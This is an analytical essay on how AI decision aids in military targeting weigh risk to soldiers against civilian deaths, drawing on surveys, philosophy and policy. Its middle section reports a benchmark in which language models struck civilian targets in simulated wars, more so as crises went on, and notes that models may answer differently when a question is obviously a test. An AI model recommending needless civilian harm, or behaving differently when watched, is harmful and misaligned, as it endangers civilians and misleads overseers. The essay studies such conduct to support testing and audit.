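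Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes genuine accidents from systemic collateral damage, the deaths that result from an organisation's rules, procedures and training. Crawford argues that armies tend to explain such deaths as accidents or blame individuals, and so overlook the rule that made them likely. An objective in widely used software is such a rule. The 300 deaths were predictable when someone set the cut-off, even if none of the thousand strikes involved a mistake.

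*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises ethical governors for judging single actions or short plans. It proposes a running measure, called "mechanical guilt", of how far a machine has departed from acceptable behaviour. If each strike within its cut-off counts as acceptable, the measure stays at zero through all thousand strikes, so it would help only if the designers made it track the total number of deaths as well.

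An army could also set a budget, such as 100 expected civilian deaths a month across a whole command. That would stop the total from growing unnoticed and remove the incentive to split strikes. But a command that used up its budget by the twentieth would have to refuse strikes it would have approved on the first, so people living near a target would be safer late in the month only because the budget had run out. A constant exchange rate treats them the same on every date but doesn't limit the total. An army that used both would have to revise the rate when deaths ran ahead of the budget. A person would have to make that revision openly, because software that adjusted the rate automatically would be changing the value of a life from one week to the next.

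## How do people and language models make the choice when tested?

Experiments suggest that experts on the law and ethics of war, the obvious people to ask for the weights in an objective, would give very different answers. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested how reliably people apply the proportionality rule in *Unreliable Protection*. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, 289 academics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 American citizens read two military scenarios and said how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

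The academics and officers responded sensibly when relevant facts changed, unlike the ordinary citizens. But the members of neither group came reasonably close to agreeing with each other. An expert might reliably accept more deaths for a more valuable target, but nobody could predict whether his starting number would be five or fifty. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experiment on targeted killing with 331 lawyers and legal academics, also found that their judgements responded to relevant facts.

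Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. Two scenarios are too few to show that the two armies differ this way in general, and officers may set different limits in a war than in a survey.

Some of the disagreement about civilian deaths is political. *Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments* (Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler) reports six studies in Israel and the United States. According to *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026), most participants read about a country that was defending itself and planned to strike an enemy headquarters in a populated area. They then gave the largest number of unintended civilian deaths they would accept. People on the right gave higher numbers than people on the left, even when the countries were fictional and the participants imagined themselves as neutral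 observers. The gap had more to do with how much people cared about harm to individuals than with loyalty to a group. So an engineer who collected such judgements couldn't remove the gap by hiding which countries were involved.

People's approval of a strike also depends on what they know about the victim. In five experiments with 2,204 people, *What I don't know can hurt you* (2024) asked whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous target if a bystander would also die. More than twice as many people approved when they didn't know who the bystander was as when he was an innocent civilian. Some increase is reasonable, because an unknown person might be a fighter. But the law presumes that he is a civilian, and people who would reject a strike if a screen labeled him "civilian" may approve it if the label is "unidentified".

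### American soldiers and foreign civilians

In August 2014 the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave a large, representative sample of Americans a mock news story about a Taliban chemical weapons laboratory in an Afghan village. American forces could shell it, which would kill 200 civilians and put no soldiers at risk, or attack house to house, which would kill soldiers but no civilians. OpenGlobalRights' *Use of force* reports that 50.5% preferred the house-to-house attack when five soldiers would die, but nearly three-quarters preferred shelling when 50 would die.

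Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, then tested a choice like the one President Truman faced in 1945. They surveyed a representative sample of Americans in July 2015, according to Stanford News (2017). The sample was 620 people when they first reported results, according to Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*. In the survey's story, as described in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017), a war with Iran has killed 10,000 American soldiers and reached a standstill. The president can march on Tehran, which would kill 20,000 soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock the Iranian government into surrendering.

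| Attack that spares the soldiers | Civilians killed per soldier saved | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery, 200 Afghan civilians against 50 soldiers | 4 | Nearly 75% |
| Conventional bombing, 100,000 Iranian civilians against 20,000 soldiers | 5 | 67% |
| Nuclear bombing, 100,000 against 20,000 | 5 | 55.6% |
| Artillery, 200 against 5 | 40 | About half |
| Nuclear bombing, 2 million against 20,000 | 100 | 47.7% |

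If everyone had a fixed exchange rate between soldiers' and civilians' lives, the Afghan answers would mean that about half of Americans valued one soldier more than 40 Afghan civilians, and a quarter valued one soldier less than four. The Iranian answers make fixed rates hard to believe. Raising the number of civilian deaths twentyfold reduced support for the nuclear strike by only eight percentage points. Either nearly half of Americans would accept 100 foreign civilian deaths to save one soldier, or many of them weren't paying much attention to the number.

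The Iranian story also doesn't test risk transfer alone, because the bombing kills civilians deliberately. The law and Kasher and Yadlin both forbid that, however many soldiers it would save. The result shows that many people hold the rule against aiming at civilians only weakly, but they might weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives differently when nobody intends the civilian deaths.

Offering only two options also affects what people choose. When the researchers added a diplomatic settlement to the Iranian story, 41.1% chose it and 40.3% preferred the nuclear strike, according to *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017). Apparently, some people who choose bombing over an invasion would rather have a settlement than either.

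Dill and Schubiger's *Attitudes toward the Use of Force* avoided some of these problems by varying many features at once. In August 2017 the researchers told 3,000 Americans about an American invasion of an imaginary country called Esor. Each person saw five pairs of strategies for the whole war and chose one from each pair. The strategies had random figures for American, enemy and civilian casualties, cost and chance of success. Each person also saw pairs of individual air attacks and chose one from each pair. Because the figures varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one.

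Three million foreign civilian casualties and 20,000 American military casualties each made people about 20 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy. This ratio of about 150 civilians to one soldier may not show how people weighed one against the other. The civilian figures ranged from 3,000 to three million and the American ones from 200 to 200,000, to match the proportions in past wars. Someone who noticed only whether a figure was high or low within its range would produce a similar ratio.

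The answers about individual attacks support this suspicion. People were 31 points less likely to choose an attack that would kill about 2,000 civilians than one that would kill almost none. So 2,000 deaths in one attack had a bigger effect than three million casualties in a war. Part of the reason may be that the attacks put no Americans in danger, so people could focus more on the civilians. An engineer could get very different weights from the same 3,000 people depending on whether the questions were about attacks or strategies.

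The people in this survey also ignored most of the distinctions that McMahan draws. They gave civilian deaths about the same weight whether or not terrorists based in Esor were about to attack the United States, and regardless of how much the civilians contributed to the war. In Sagan and Valentino's 2014 experiments, by contrast, Americans more readily accepted the deaths of villagers who supported the Taliban politically. Most people presumably need to hear McMahan's argument before they can accept or reject it, so their first answers are weak evidence against it.

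Nationality had a clearer effect. *Weighing Lives in War* found that Americans accept the unintended deaths of foreign civilians much more readily than those of American civilians. *Inconstant Care* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2023) compared the United States, Britain and Israel, and found that Israelis were the most likely to protect their own soldiers over foreign civilians. More nationalistic people also tended to favor their own soldiers, as did people who thought that soldiers had not consented to risk their lives. Shmuel Galai's argument about conscripts therefore seems to match how many Israelis think, though this doesn't show that the argument is right.

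Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers, while the Israeli public was readier to shift risk onto civilians. These findings are compatible because different people answered different questions. But a developer who wanted software to reflect "Israeli values" would get a different result depending on which of the two studies he used.

### Officers and cadets

Training seems to affect how officers would weigh the risk to their soldiers against the risk to civilians. Bell (2024), in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war*, surveyed 1,126 people training to be US Army officers. (IHL is international humanitarian law, or the law of war.) Bell asked them whether they would risk the safety of members of their unit to limit civilian deaths. New trainees were mostly ambivalent or put their unit first, while cadets finishing four years at West Point put civilians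 first. Trainees finishing a part-time programme at a civilian university or a three-month course had changed little or not at all.

Inkstick's *How to Train Your Dragon Part I* describes an even sharper change on a related question at West Point, where new cadets broadly favoured killing civilians to save soldiers and final-year cadets broadly opposed it. Civilian students' views didn't change during university, so growing older probably doesn't explain the difference.

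Bell surveyed different people at the beginning and end of training, so some of the change could come from who drops out. West Point also differs from the other programmes in many ways besides its hours of legal training, and its cadets may simply learn which answer their teachers want. Like Walzer's "some risk", the survey question doesn't specify how much risk to accept, so a cadet who would accept a 1% risk to his unit and one who would accept 20% could both tick "strongly agree".

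Bell also asked veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about their leaders. The veterans reported that West Point graduates enforced the law of war more than other officers did. Units whose leaders stressed protecting civilians also gave it much higher priority, even after Bell accounted for factors such as enemy threat and time under fire. But the same veterans described both the leader and the unit, so someone who admired his lieutenant might remember both as better than they were.

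Political differences appear among future officers too. For *The moral foundations of restraint*, Bell, Gift and Monten (2022) surveyed cadets in 12 university training battalions who were about to become officers. Those who leaned Democratic generally gave civilian protection higher priority, relative to military advantage and force protection, than those who leaned Republican.

### Language models in simulated wars

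Toby Drinkall's 2025 benchmark, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how language models choose targets. In each simulation, one model played six unnamed countries in a 14-turn air conflict. Each turn, a country could take up to three of 30 actions, which ranged from sending messages to bombing a hospital. Drinkall ran 90 simulations, 30 for each of three models, with equal numbers set in the South China Sea, eastern Europe and the Middle East.

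| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Such strikes per simulation | Casualty value, turns 1–4 | Casualty value, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

Across all three models, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The region made little difference to how often models struck civilian targets. Llama and Gemini differed by a statistically significant amount in the number of such strikes, but GPT-4o did not differ significantly from either.

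The casualty values are averages across the targets a model struck, not numbers of deaths that it agreed to. Drinkall gave each type of target a fixed value, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital, based on three historical attacks. He averaged the values of all the strikes on civilian targets and on "dual-use" targets, which serve both civilians and armies. This average can fall as the harm grows. A model that bombed one hospital would score 210, but if it also bombed ten bridges, it would score about 24, even though the expected deaths would have risen from 210 to 260. Drinkall recommends using the values only to compare models.

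Newer models have since replaced all three, so these rates are weak evidence about the software an army might buy today. The set-up may also have encouraged violence, because half of the 30 actions were strikes. No officers played the same simulation, so we can't tell whether the models did worse than people would have. The rise over time is the result most worth checking on newer models, because a planning team may use the same tool throughout a crisis, and a test made up of single, separate questions would miss any such change.

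For the choice between soldiers and civilians, the bigger problem is that all four of Drinkall's measures count only harm to civilians or strikes on places civilians use. Drinkall also describes a test by Mavi and colleagues (2025) that measures how often models refuse unlawful orders. This test is useful, but an air strike and a ground assault may both be lawful, and a model that refused every unlawful order could still always recommend the lawful plan that was safest for soldiers.

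### Learning the objective from people's answers

An engineer could show people many pairs of plans and let software find the exchange rate that best predicts their choices, instead of choosing the rate directly. Reed and colleagues did something similar when they fitted their model's weights to the judgements of 86 experts. If people disagree, a rate found this way depends heavily on how the engineer combines their answers, even though it looks like a measurement.

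Suppose five officers have exchange rates of 0.5, 1, 1, 5 and 100 civilians per soldier. The average is 21.5. In the example of fighters shelling a road from a house, any rate above 20 favours the air strike. The software would therefore recommend the strike, although four of the five officers would reject it. The median rate is 1, which favours the armoured vehicles. The engineer could also average the number of soldiers each officer considers equal to one civilian (2, 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.01). That average is 0.84, or about 1.2 civilians per soldier. Both averages are calculated correctly from the same five opinions, but they give very different rates.

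Software that copied the majority would avoid this problem but create another. In the 2014 survey, Americans were almost evenly divided over accepting 40 Afghan civilian deaths to save one soldier, so the software's rate would be just under 40. If that rate also applied to smaller numbers, the software would bomb the house, adding four expected civilian deaths to prevent 0.2 expected soldier deaths.

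It also matters whether the software learns from what people prefer or from what they will accept. In one survey, 47.7% of Americans preferred the nuclear strike that killed two million Iranians, but about 59% would have supported a president who ordered it. Commanders may likewise approve a recommendation they wouldn't have chosen themselves. A decision aid that treated each approval as evidence of what commanders prefer could learn to repeat its own recommendations with growing confidence.

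Better surveys could fix some of this, but they couldn't show that a common preference is justified. Kasher and Yadlin disagree with Margalit and Walzer about whether soldiers may put their own safety before that of foreign civilians, and counting how many people prefer this doesn't settle the question. The respondents also belong to the side whose soldiers would benefit, and nobody asked the Afghan villagers what trade-off between soldiers' and civilians' lives they would accept.

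Philosophers also start from intuitions, but they check them against similar cases and give them up when they can't find a reason for reacting differently. Margalit and Walzer expect readers to share their reactions to the four groups of hostages, and McMahan appeals to what most people think about killing a bystander. They would ask someone who would accept 40 civilian deaths for one soldier in Afghanistan but none in Ohio to explain why. Fitting software to the answers skips this check and preserves the inconsistency.

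*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment on experts, concludes that their wide disagreement casts serious doubt on their ability to give practical guidance. That is a fair conclusion about exact numbers, but people who can't agree whether the limit should be five deaths or fifty may still agree that 5,000 is too many. Human judgements can therefore help to rule out extreme settings. They can also reveal where a tool treats two similar cases differently, and soldiers' judgements are valuable for estimating how dangerous a search would be. None of these uses requires the software to copy anyone's exchange rate.

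### Measuring a model's exchange rate

Dill and Schubiger's method would work on a language model with few changes. Testers would describe two plans that are equally lawful and equally likely to succeed, vary the expected soldier and civilian deaths independently, and ask which plan the model recommends. They could then fit the choices to

$$\ln\frac{P(1)}{P(2)} = -s\,(S_1 - S_2) - c\,(C_1 - C_2)$$

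where $P(1)$ and $P(2)$ are the probabilities that the model recommends each plan, $S$ and $C$ are the expected soldier and civilian deaths, and $s$ and $c$ are the weights that best match the answers. The exchange rate is $s/c$.

For example, if $s$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.2, a soldier counts as much as five civilians. At that rate the armoured vehicles are better than the air strike on the house, but the formula predicts that the model would still recommend the air strike about 35% of the time. A tester should therefore report how consistent the answers are as well as the rate. That requires asking each question many times, because even with 100 repetitions, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

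The questions should cover a wide range, from plans that save four soldiers for each extra civilian killed to plans that kill hundreds of civilians for each soldier saved. Some pairs should include a plan that is worse for both groups, because a model that recommends it isn't using the numbers properly. Testers would then repeat the questions with one change at a time:

- Swap the order of the plans. The recommendation should stay the same.
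- Multiply all the deaths by ten. A model with a constant exchange rate would keep the same rate.
- Change the civilians' citizenship, as in the kibbutz cases.
- Call them "unidentified people" instead of civilians, while keeping the expected number of civilian deaths the same.
- Add the option of waiting or going round the house.
- Ask at the beginning and end of a long simulated crisis.
- Tell the model that its commander's priority is force protection.

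The last change matters because an army buys a whole product, including the instructions its maker wrote for the model. Two products built on the same model could have quite different exchange rates, so testers should examine each product as soldiers would use it. They should also put some of the choices inside ordinary planning work, because a model may answer differently when the question is obviously a test.

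If a model refuses to answer whenever a strike would kill many civilians, and the testers discard those cases, they will estimate its rate only from strikes that kill few. They should report refusals separately, along with the numbers in the questions the model refused. Finally, officers should answer the same questions under the same time limits to provide the human comparison that Drinkall's benchmark lacks.

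## Who should set the terms, and should they be numbers?

Testers can measure the rate at which a product trades risk to soldiers against risk to civilians, but they can't say whether that rate is too high until somebody has decided what it should be. Many specialists in the law of war think nobody should settle this with a number. They think turning civilian deaths into figures for a computer to weigh would damage the judgement the law expects of a commander.

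### The case against numbers

Critics of quantification trace the habit to the Vietnam War, when American officials tracked their progress with the Hamlet Evaluation System, which scored villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. Many of the inputs were opinions, some people manipulated the data, and the scores missed much of what was happening in the villages. Critics say the officials committed the McNamara fallacy, named after the defence secretary Robert McNamara, by concentrating on what they could measure and treating everything else as if it didn't matter.

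Armies later applied the same habit of counting to civilian deaths. Early estimates of collateral damage mainly covered infrastructure, but planners came to use them to predict how many people would die. After 2001 American forces relied on an estimation tool nicknamed "Bugsplat" and on tables of population density. They also carried out "signature strikes" on people whose behaviour fitted a pattern, without confirming who they were. On this account, armies were already counting before AI, which lets them do it faster and for many more targets.

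The critics worry most about how this affects the commander. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have decided in good faith with the information he had, and the ICRC's commentary allows him a "fairly broad margin of judgement". He can notice that a street looks wrong, or that an informant has a grudge, and decide how much that matters, while a program can weigh only what someone has entered. Estimates often omit secondary explosions, displacement and lost livelihoods, and a commander who receives an exact-looking figure may stop looking for what it leaves out.

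A limit can also change what a commander thinks is normal. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor, explains that the Americans intended their casualty cut-offs only to trigger higher approval, not to state how many deaths the law allows. But people's later judgements tend to move towards the first figure they see, an effect called anchoring. Once a commander knows that ten deaths need nobody else's signature, an estimate of nine can feel acceptable before he has asked how to reduce it. The law requires him to take precautions before he weighs whatever harm remains. By 2018 the Pentagon had dropped the cut-offs from its doctrine because it considered them ineffective.

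The critics want armies to build pauses into targeting wherever someone has to make a legal decision, and to allow more time when more is at stake. They want armies to train officers with comparisons of past cases instead of thresholds, and to use civilians' accounts when reviewing strikes. They also want reviewers to compare the harm planners expected with the harm that followed, counting the same things both times.

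Sloane's objection that lives and military advantage have no common measure also limits what an exchange rate can do. An officer can use a rate to help choose between two ways of taking a bridge, but not to decide how many deaths taking it would justify.

### Do people defer to the machine?

A sensible commander could treat the computer's figure as one opinion among several. There is some evidence that people in a hurry don't.

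During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as a missile heading for the battery, and the crew fired in self-defence. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. The wish to protect soldiers made the crew more likely to defer to the software's mistaken classification.

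The overreliance on Maven that Bloomberg reported before the Minab school strike is more recent evidence. The British campaign group Drone Wars reports in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) that planners finished target-matching in days, when it had taken weeks or months in earlier wars. Citing Military Times, Drone Wars adds that Maven drafts a legal justification for each strike. An officer who gets the target, the weapon and the legal argument from one program has little else to check its output against.

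Relying on an AI may also erode the skill a person needs to disagree with it. At four Polish clinics, doctors who had got used to AI help during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28% before the clinics introduced the AI. Other changes at the clinics may have contributed to the drop, and colonoscopies differ from air strikes, but anyone who stops practising a judgement could plausibly get worse at it.

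None of this shows how often officers defer to computers, and they don't always. If CNN's sources are right, senior officers ignored repeated alerts to recheck the intelligence before the Minab strike. Perhaps people under time pressure accept the software's output when it lets them carry on and dismiss it when it would make them stop. That would be worse for civilians than always deferring, because officers would ignore the software's protective features and still follow the rest.

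### Rates that nobody wrote down

The critics are right that a number can displace an officer's judgement, but his choice implies an exchange rate even if nobody states it. If he bombs the house instead of sending armoured vehicles, he accepts four more expected civilian deaths to avoid 0.2 expected soldier deaths. That is 20 civilians per soldier, whether or not the figure appears on his screen. A list of options sorted by speed can lead him to make the same trade, and he can defer to it as easily as to a list with figures.

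A member of parliament, a platoon sergeant or a lawyer for the family next door can dispute a stated rate, for example by arguing that 20 is indefensible. It's very hard to dispute a ministry's claim that it struck an appropriate balance, because nobody outside the ministry knows what the balance was.

Armies also set numerical goals for the other things they want. In *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) report that one European general hopes to identify 3,000 targets a day. They also cite slides for Britain's planned Digital Targeting Web, a set of linked systems for finding and striking targets, that give a goal of the form "XX targets in XX time". They warn that such goals can displace human judgement, and that legal and political considerations "become brittle when quantified". That is a good reason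 to distrust them, but if speed has a numerical goal and civilian safety is described only in words, staff under pressure will probably prioritise speed.

British procedure already requires numbers. As Tollast and colleagues describe it, planners must quantify the risk to civilians and reduce it, and then someone with the authority must accept the remaining risk. The critics' own proposal to compare expected with actual harm also needs numbers, because nobody can tell that strikes are killing more people than planners expected unless the planners recorded how many deaths they expected.

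The disagreement is therefore about which judgements people should make with numbers. Estimates of deaths should be numbers, with ranges to show how uncertain they are. The exchange rate between soldiers' and civilians' lives should also be a number or a range, since it compares lives with lives and the software will apply a rate whether or not anyone chooses one. The judgement that a strike is lawful should not be a number. For example, an army could require a written defence of any plan that adds more than one civilian death for each soldier it saves, without treating plans below that line as approved.

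Even this use of a figure could anchor people's judgment. An army could reduce the effect by having the commander record his own view of a plan before he sees whether it crosses the line. That takes time, and the method would need testing on officers under realistic pressure.

### Would publishing the rate help the enemy?

If an army publishes a cut-off for civilian deaths, fighters could surround themselves with just enough civilians to be safe from its strikes. For example, if the army bars strikes expected to kill more than five civilians, fighters could protect a house by keeping enough civilians nearby that a strike would be expected to kill six.

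An exchange rate is harder to exploit in this way. In the example of fighters shelling a road, an army that gives soldiers and civilians equal weight attacks with armoured vehicles if the fighters would otherwise kill more than 2.3 soldiers. Suppose the fighters bring in enough civilians to double the expected civilian deaths under every plan. The best plan is now the search on foot, with two expected soldier deaths and one expected civilian death, so the army attacks if the fighters would otherwise kill more than three soldiers. The fighters gain something, because the army's expected losses in an attack rise from 0.3 soldiers to two. But the army may still attack the house, and the fighters can't work out how many civilians would prevent that, because they don't know how many soldiers the army expects the shelling to kill.

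Most of that gain would come even if the exchange rate were not published, because it depends on the army caring about civilians, and an enemy can see that from how the army fights. Islamic State used human shields in Mosul and Raqqa without access to an official exchange rate. Secrecy is also unreliable, since the press reported the loosened American limits during that war.

Kasher and Yadlin think a soldier can demand to know why his state is risking his life, and the state cannot answer him if it keeps the rate secret. Governments can publish some of their rules and withhold others, as Britain did when it released its main targeting policy with parts blacked out. A government could publish a range for the rate and name the office that sets it, but withhold the values for particular operations until those operations are over. Limits for individual targets have the strongest case for secrecy,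 because an enemy could act on those directly.

### Who should choose?

Luban would rather leave the question to whoever writes the rules of engagement than to soldiers under fire, even though the soldiers know the situation on the street best. Anyone may prefer his own life to a stranger's without claiming to matter more "in God's eyes". A soldier choosing between throwing a grenade into a cellar and shouting a warning has this reason to favour himself, as does the family inside, so only a third party can choose without it. Luban does not base his view on the idea that it is easier, emotionally or morally, to put other people in danger from a headquarters.

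That is a strong argument against letting the soldier set the exchange rate, but it doesn't make the headquarters officer impartial. He may know the soldiers, he will have to write to their parents, and their deaths may end his career, while he will probably never meet the family. He wouldn't be protecting his own life, but he might still favor the soldiers out of loyalty. He also can't tell from headquarters how dangerous a particular house is. It makes sense for soldiers to estimate the danger and for someone else to decide how much danger is worth accepting. Soldiers would then have a reason to exaggerate, so someone has to check their estimates afterwards.

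Software suppliers should not set the terms, even though their engineers are far from the fighting and in no danger. Nobody elected them, they answer to a customer that bears the risk to soldiers but not the risk to civilians, and they may never learn what effect their default settings had. According to people familiar with the Pentagon's contracts, quoted by Bloomberg and cited by Drone Wars, the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data in Maven. These people also said that users of such tools often come to believe something different from what the contract provides. The supplier and the users can then each assume that the other is checking the data. A supplier should have to list every default that can shift risk between soldiers and civilians, and a government official should have to sign for each one.

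Ministers have a much better claim to set the terms, because they send the soldiers and voters can remove them from office. But they can't approve each strike in a large war. At one minute each, 3,000 targets would take 50 hours. Tollast and colleagues argue that British ministers and officials became used to close involvement during the slower campaigns against terrorists, and will have to delegate more or be "more precise in the parameters" they set. An official told them that damage now appears on social media at once and brings demands for ministers to account for it. This may make ministers cautious about civilian deaths, but it also gives them a reason to keep their instructions vague, so that the blame falls on whoever ordered the strike. Ministers would find it harder to avoid blame this way if they had to put their names to an exchange rate between the risk to soldiers and the risk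 to civilians.

Legislatures can compel ministers to state a rate and explain it, but they are too slow to adjust it during a campaign. They also represent the soldiers' families but not the enemy civilians. Sagan and Valentino's surveys suggest that a legislature that followed its voters might write into law a rate that accepts a very large number of civilian deaths for each soldier saved. The legal duties to spare civilians therefore have to set a minimum level of protection that no vote can lower.

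None of these candidates speaks for the people who would bear the added risk. The critics recommend reviewing those people's accounts after a strike, which is useful, but by then the rate has already influenced the strike. Before setting the rate, ministers could take evidence from survivors of earlier wars. Enemy civilians still wouldn't have a vote, but somebody would at least have to answer them.

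Setting the terms is harder when allies share targets. The UK government's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which tells industry what the Digital Targeting Web must do, asks for British targeting data to go directly to an ally's weapon where priorities require it. If two allies accept different numbers of civilian deaths to protect a soldier, the system could send a target to the one that accepts more, though neither government chose that result. Tollast and colleagues raise a related danger, that one force may recognise a risk to civilians while an unconnected allied system marks the same target as legitimate. So allies need to agree on at least a common ceiling, or attach the stricter country's limit to each target.

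Ministers should probably set the rate within the law, with legislators examining it and commanders free to depart from it when they can give a reason. Commanders need that freedom because a fixed rate is the same whether the people in a building are bystanders or hostages whom the army has come to rescue.

### What governments had decided by late 2026

The American programme that began in 2022 came closest to addressing the balance between the risk to soldiers and the risk to civilians. The Pentagon's action plan of that August created a centre of experts and placed specialists in the commands to study the people around a target and learn from past mistakes. This gave commanders better information about the risk to civilians but didn't set how much danger soldiers should accept to reduce it. The Pentagon has since cut back much of the programme, and Tollast and colleagues quote its stated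 preference for "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". Allam and Rose (2026), in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, reported that the United States was sending no delegation to a September meeting at NATO headquarters, although it had co-founded the group that met there.

In Congress, lawmakers have concentrated on human control. The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would stop the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons unless a person authorises it, and would restrict the use of AI in nuclear launches and in surveillance of Americans. But a rule that a person must approve every strike is compatible with any exchange rate between the risk to soldiers and the risk to civilians. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) covers a broader set of questions for members to ask defence officials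 about AI targeting and protections against civilian harm. A hearing on those subjects would be a good time to ask what exchange rate the Pentagon's settings imply.

Supplier terms have the same gap. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, whose model Claude is among the AI tools in Maven, allow every lawful use of its models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Neither exception would have affected a decision aid that ranks lawful strikes for an officer to approve, so Claude could have put the air strike first every time without breaching Anthropic's terms. A supplier's limits are also a weak safeguard, because an army that dislikes one company's terms can look for another company.

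Britain's policy is "meaningful human control". According to POST (2026), the British Parliament's science and technology office, this includes human responsibility and accountability, and Britain doesn't currently use lethal autonomous weapons. The government has announced £1 billion for the Digital Targeting Web, with the first parts due in 2026. It requires humans to stay in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions", a phrase that presumably describes the software's role. It also requires AI support to stay within the legal framework for targeting. The government doesn't mention civilian harm in its requirements, or require the software to compare the danger to civilians with the danger to soldiers.

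Some British officials seem to want less delay than this policy suggests. Tollast and colleagues quote presentation slides in which the targeting organisation describes its approach as "automation by default, human by exception". In other slides, legal and ethical checks "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues point out that checks add steps, so they can't be expected to save time. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, call for mandatory testing and for openness about how Britain uses these systems. They also describe an August agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. If the data include which strikes commanders approved, the software could learn how Ukrainians weigh risk while defending their own country, and British forces might then apply that balance elsewhere.

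Governments have spent years discussing lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly called for a treaty by 2026. Drone Wars wrote before the convention's review meeting in November 2026 that larger military powers had weakened the draft text. Such a treaty would cover weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but there is no comparable forum for decision aids. The ICRC's 2024 report on the challenges of modern conflict warns that new technology and weakening legal protections together create systemic risks for civilians. The report addresses civilian protection as well as human control, but it doesn't cover how much risk soldiers should take.

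### What an auditor would need

The British requirements do include something useful. The UK government asks for "immutable audit trails" and an auditable record of the whole chain of decisions. Such a trail could show who changed a file and when. But if the software never estimated the danger to soldiers, an auditor would have nothing to compare with the civilian deaths. To make the balance open to audit, the record of each recommendation would need to contain:

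- every plan the software considered, including waiting, and the reason it dropped any of them
- the expected deaths among own soldiers, partner forces and civilians under each plan, with ranges, the age of the data and the name of whoever changed an estimate
- the objective in force at the time, with its weights, limits and default settings, and the official who approved them
- what the commander saw, in what order and for how long, including any alerts he dismissed
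- what he chose, and his reason in his own words
- what happened afterwards to each group, including deaths that outside investigators found later

An auditor can use the recorded plans, estimates and choice to work out which exchange rates between civilian and soldier deaths fit a decision. Suppose that on Monday a commander chooses an air strike over a patrol, accepting four more expected civilian deaths to avoid 0.2 expected soldier deaths. His rate is then at least 20 civilian deaths per soldier death. On Thursday he chooses the patrol, accepting 0.5 more expected soldier deaths to avoid three expected civilian deaths, so his rate is at most six. No single rate fits both choices. He may have a good reason, such as a different duty to the people in the second building, but without the record nobody would know to ask for it.

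Planners can test their estimates by comparing them with actual deaths over many strikes. One strike proves little, because an estimate of 0.3 deaths is compatible with nobody dying or with three people dying. Across a thousand such strikes, planners would expect about 300 deaths, and a count of 600 would be far too high to blame on bad luck. This check requires a count of the dead. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises Britain's defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without that record, the ministry could not test its predictions even if it logged every one.

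The estimates for soldiers need checking just as much. Suppose planners choose a strike over a search, expecting it to kill four more civilians but save two soldiers, a rate of two civilians per soldier saved. If the army has lost ten soldiers in fifty searches of similar houses, an average of 0.2 per search, then the strike saved no more than that and the true rate was at least 20. But the army may have searched only the houses that looked safe, so the auditor would have to compare houses that looked equally dangerous, which is possible only if planners recorded how dangerous each house looked beforehand.
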